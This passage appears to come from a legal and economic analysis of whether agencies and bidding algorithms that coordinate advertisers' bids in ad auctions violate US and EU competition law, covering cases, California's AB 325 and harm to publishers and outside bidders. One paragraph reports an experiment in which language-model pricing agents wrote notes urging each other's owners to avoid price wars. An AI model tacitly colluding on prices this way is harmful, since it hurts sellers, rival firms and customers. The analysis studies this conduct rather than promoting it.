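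Clients who don't know that their agency is coordinating their bids have not agreed with each other, but the agency may still face a claim over its contracts. The decision in *Gibson* depended on the fact that the licences left each hotel free to compete. But a contract that lets an agency withhold a client's bids to help a competitor affects competition directly, so a court could examine it under the rule of reason. The claimant would then have to define a market and show real harm. Google's Project Bernanke, which secretly suppressed some advertisers' bids, raises a similar question about a platform acting without its customers' knowledge.

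Competitors do not form an illegal agreement merely by using the same software, even if their whole industry uses it. In the Atlantic City case, a research group supporting the hotels gave the example of petrol stations that all use the same spreadsheet formula. The Third Circuit agreed that courts should not punish that, and distinguished it from software that combines competitors' private data. By the same reasoning, two shops that both use Google's autobidder are not in a cartel merely because Google holds data on both. The claimant would have to show that one shop's bid depended on the other's private information, and that the shops had accepted this.

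*VM Remonts* (2016) is a close European parallel to advertisers sharing an agency. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Latvian tender in which an outside adviser had prepared bids for three competing suppliers. The court held that a company is liable for such an adviser's conduct if it controlled the adviser, knew of the anticompetitive plan and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk. An advertiser could be liable under the last condition if it learned that its agency was bidding for a direct rival in the same auctions and asked no questions.

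In *Eturas*, also from 2016, the same court considered travel agencies that shared a booking system. The system's operator had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that a national court could presume an agency had taken part if it knew of the message and did not object, though the agency could rebut the presumption. The national court could not presume knowledge merely because the operator had sent the message.

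### Whether these cases reach buyers

The hotel and rent cases all concern sellers who allegedly raised prices. Their reasoning about agreement should also apply to buyers, since Section 1 covers both. The Third Circuit relies on a buyer-side case, *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), to show that exchanging information can support an inference of price fixing. In that case, oil companies shared data on what they paid their employees.

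Doctors and hospitals accuse health insurers of using software from a company called MultiPlan to hold down payments for out-of-network treatment. In June 2025 a federal judge in Chicago allowed antitrust claims to proceed. The insurers are buyers, like advertisers in an ad auction, so the alleged harm is a low price for the seller. But MultiPlan's software recommends payments after treatment, whereas an autobidder bids for an ad slot before it is sold. No US appeals court has ruled on software that coordinates bids in an ad auction.

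### The California and New York statutes

California's AB 325 amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, effective January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommendations. The competitor data need not be confidential.

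California's AB 325 appears to apply to buyers, because its definition of price includes what a business pays its workers, and in that case the business is the buyer. A bidding agent that used one client's valuation to decide another's bid would probably fit the law's definition of a common pricing algorithm. The claimant would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion, so the law doesn't make the agent's software illegal in itself.

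AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint under the Cartwright Act must plausibly allege a conspiracy, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could greatly help a publisher that sees only low bids and needs the agency's internal records to find out why.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, is much narrower. It covers only residential rents, so it does not apply to advertisers. It bars landlords from using software that coordinates rents by combining several landlords' data, and it can apply to a landlord that acts recklessly. RealPage challenged the law in federal court on free-speech grounds before it took effect.

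### Separate learners with no common agent

If two advertisers each run their own software and the programs end up bidding low, there is normally no agreement under US law. The Third Circuit accepts that firms in a concentrated market may watch each other and avoid price cuts without conspiring. The programs in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions did less than this, because they had no memory of their rivals' bids.

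A claimant would have to connect the firms in some other way. Messages in which they agreed to use the same algorithm or settings would be enough. A harder case is the fixed bidding schedule that Kolumbus and Nisan describe, which each program follows as long as the other does. A court might see an offer and an acceptance if one company published such a schedule and a rival copied it, but would probably see lawful parallel conduct if both programs found the schedule independently.

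Language models add a further problem because they write down reasons. In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, the agents wrote notes warning against price wars. The Atlantic City guests relied on a similar remark by a Cendyn executive, who urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". It is unsettled whether a program's notes could show its owner's intent, especially if the owner never read them. An owner that read the notes and kept the program running would be in a weaker position, although knowing about one's own software is different from agreeing with a competitor.

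The FTC can challenge some conduct without proving an agreement, because Section 5 of its founding statute bans unfair methods of competition, including some conduct by a single firm. In a 2023 monopoly case, separate from its suit over ad auctions, the FTC alleges that Amazon designed an algorithm called Project Nessie to exploit rivals' reactions, using it to raise prices where it predicted that other shops would follow. A judge allowed that claim to proceed in 2024. However, a federal appeals court limited the reach of Section 5 in *Du Pont v. FTC* (1984), when it refused to let the FTC condemn parallel practices that firms had adopted independently for legitimate reasons.

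EU law also requires direct or indirect contact between firms for a concerted practice, and firms may adapt to what they observe in the market. California's new provision doesn't cover tacit collusion between two advertisers with separate programs, because they are not using a common algorithm. A regulator that wanted to stop tacit collusion would need a rule about outcomes or program design, such as one requiring the regret-based audits that Hartline and co-authors propose.

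### Whether cheaper ads are a harm

The usual economic objection to a buyer cartel, that sellers respond to low prices by producing less, is weak for search ads in the short run. Once someone has typed a query, a search engine can show an ad at almost no cost. In the earlier market with four coalition members and one truthful outsider, nearly all the seller's loss was a transfer to advertisers.

The seller may also have been charging too much. In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and found that Google could raise the price of text ads without fear of competitors. Decarolis and Rovigatti, who found lower Google revenue after agency mergers, argue that strong agencies can offset some of that power. If a shop pays less for each click that leads to a sale, competition may push it to lower its own prices.

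Return-on-spend bidding weakens the argument that coordination benefits customers by giving advertisers savings to pass on. When the return-on-spend constraint binds, a value maximiser spends every saving on more slots. In the market with Beta(4,1) outside bids, the coalition paid one dollar per dollar of scaled value both with and without coordination. Its advertising cost per sale did not fall, so it had no saving to pass on. Customers could benefit only if coalition members had surplus they could not spend on slots and the advertisers used it to cut prices.

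In the same market, when several bidders outside the coalition bid truthfully, the seller's revenue barely fell, but those bidders lost about a third of their surplus. A small shop outside the coalition gains nothing from Google's lower revenue and loses customers to better-organised rivals. The coalition also wins slots that outsiders value more than its members do.

Publishers bear much of the loss on ad exchanges. If an exchange keeps 20% of each payment, a one-dollar fall in the price costs the exchange 20 cents and the publisher 80 cents. A news site that earns less from each reader may publish less, so the usual objection to buyer cartels, that they reduce supply, applies in the long run even though showing each ad costs almost nothing. A powerful exchange could also respond by raising its fee, which would reduce publishers' revenue further.

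US law largely rejects the argument that a cartel's victim deserved it. In *Knevelbaard Dairies v. Kraft Foods* (2000), dairy farmers accused cheese makers of conspiring to push down the price of milk. The Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that a buyers' conspiracy is harmless because it might lower prices for consumers, and it applied the same principle under California law. There is also a practical reason to reject the argument. To excuse a cartel because the seller is dominant, courts would have to work out the competitive price and check that the cartel had not pushed the price below it. Congress has passed exemptions when it wanted to give weaker parties bargaining power, as it did for farmers' cooperatives in 1922, but it has not passed one for advertisers.

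The debate still matters outside per se cases because a court applying the rule of reason would have to weigh the agency's benefits against the harm to sellers and outsiders. Article 101 allows an exemption if an agreement improves efficiency and gives consumers a fair share of the gain, provided that the restriction is necessary and leaves enough competition. A coalition would struggle to show that withholding bids is necessary, since an agency can supply its data and expertise without doing so.

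Damages depend on what the seller would have earned without the agreement. In the four-member market, the seller's loss is nearly twice as large when measured against independent value maximisers as when measured against truthful bidders. A seller would claim the larger figure. A defendant could fairly reply that some of that revenue came from overbidding, and that a court should not assume the advertisers would have kept overbidding for years.
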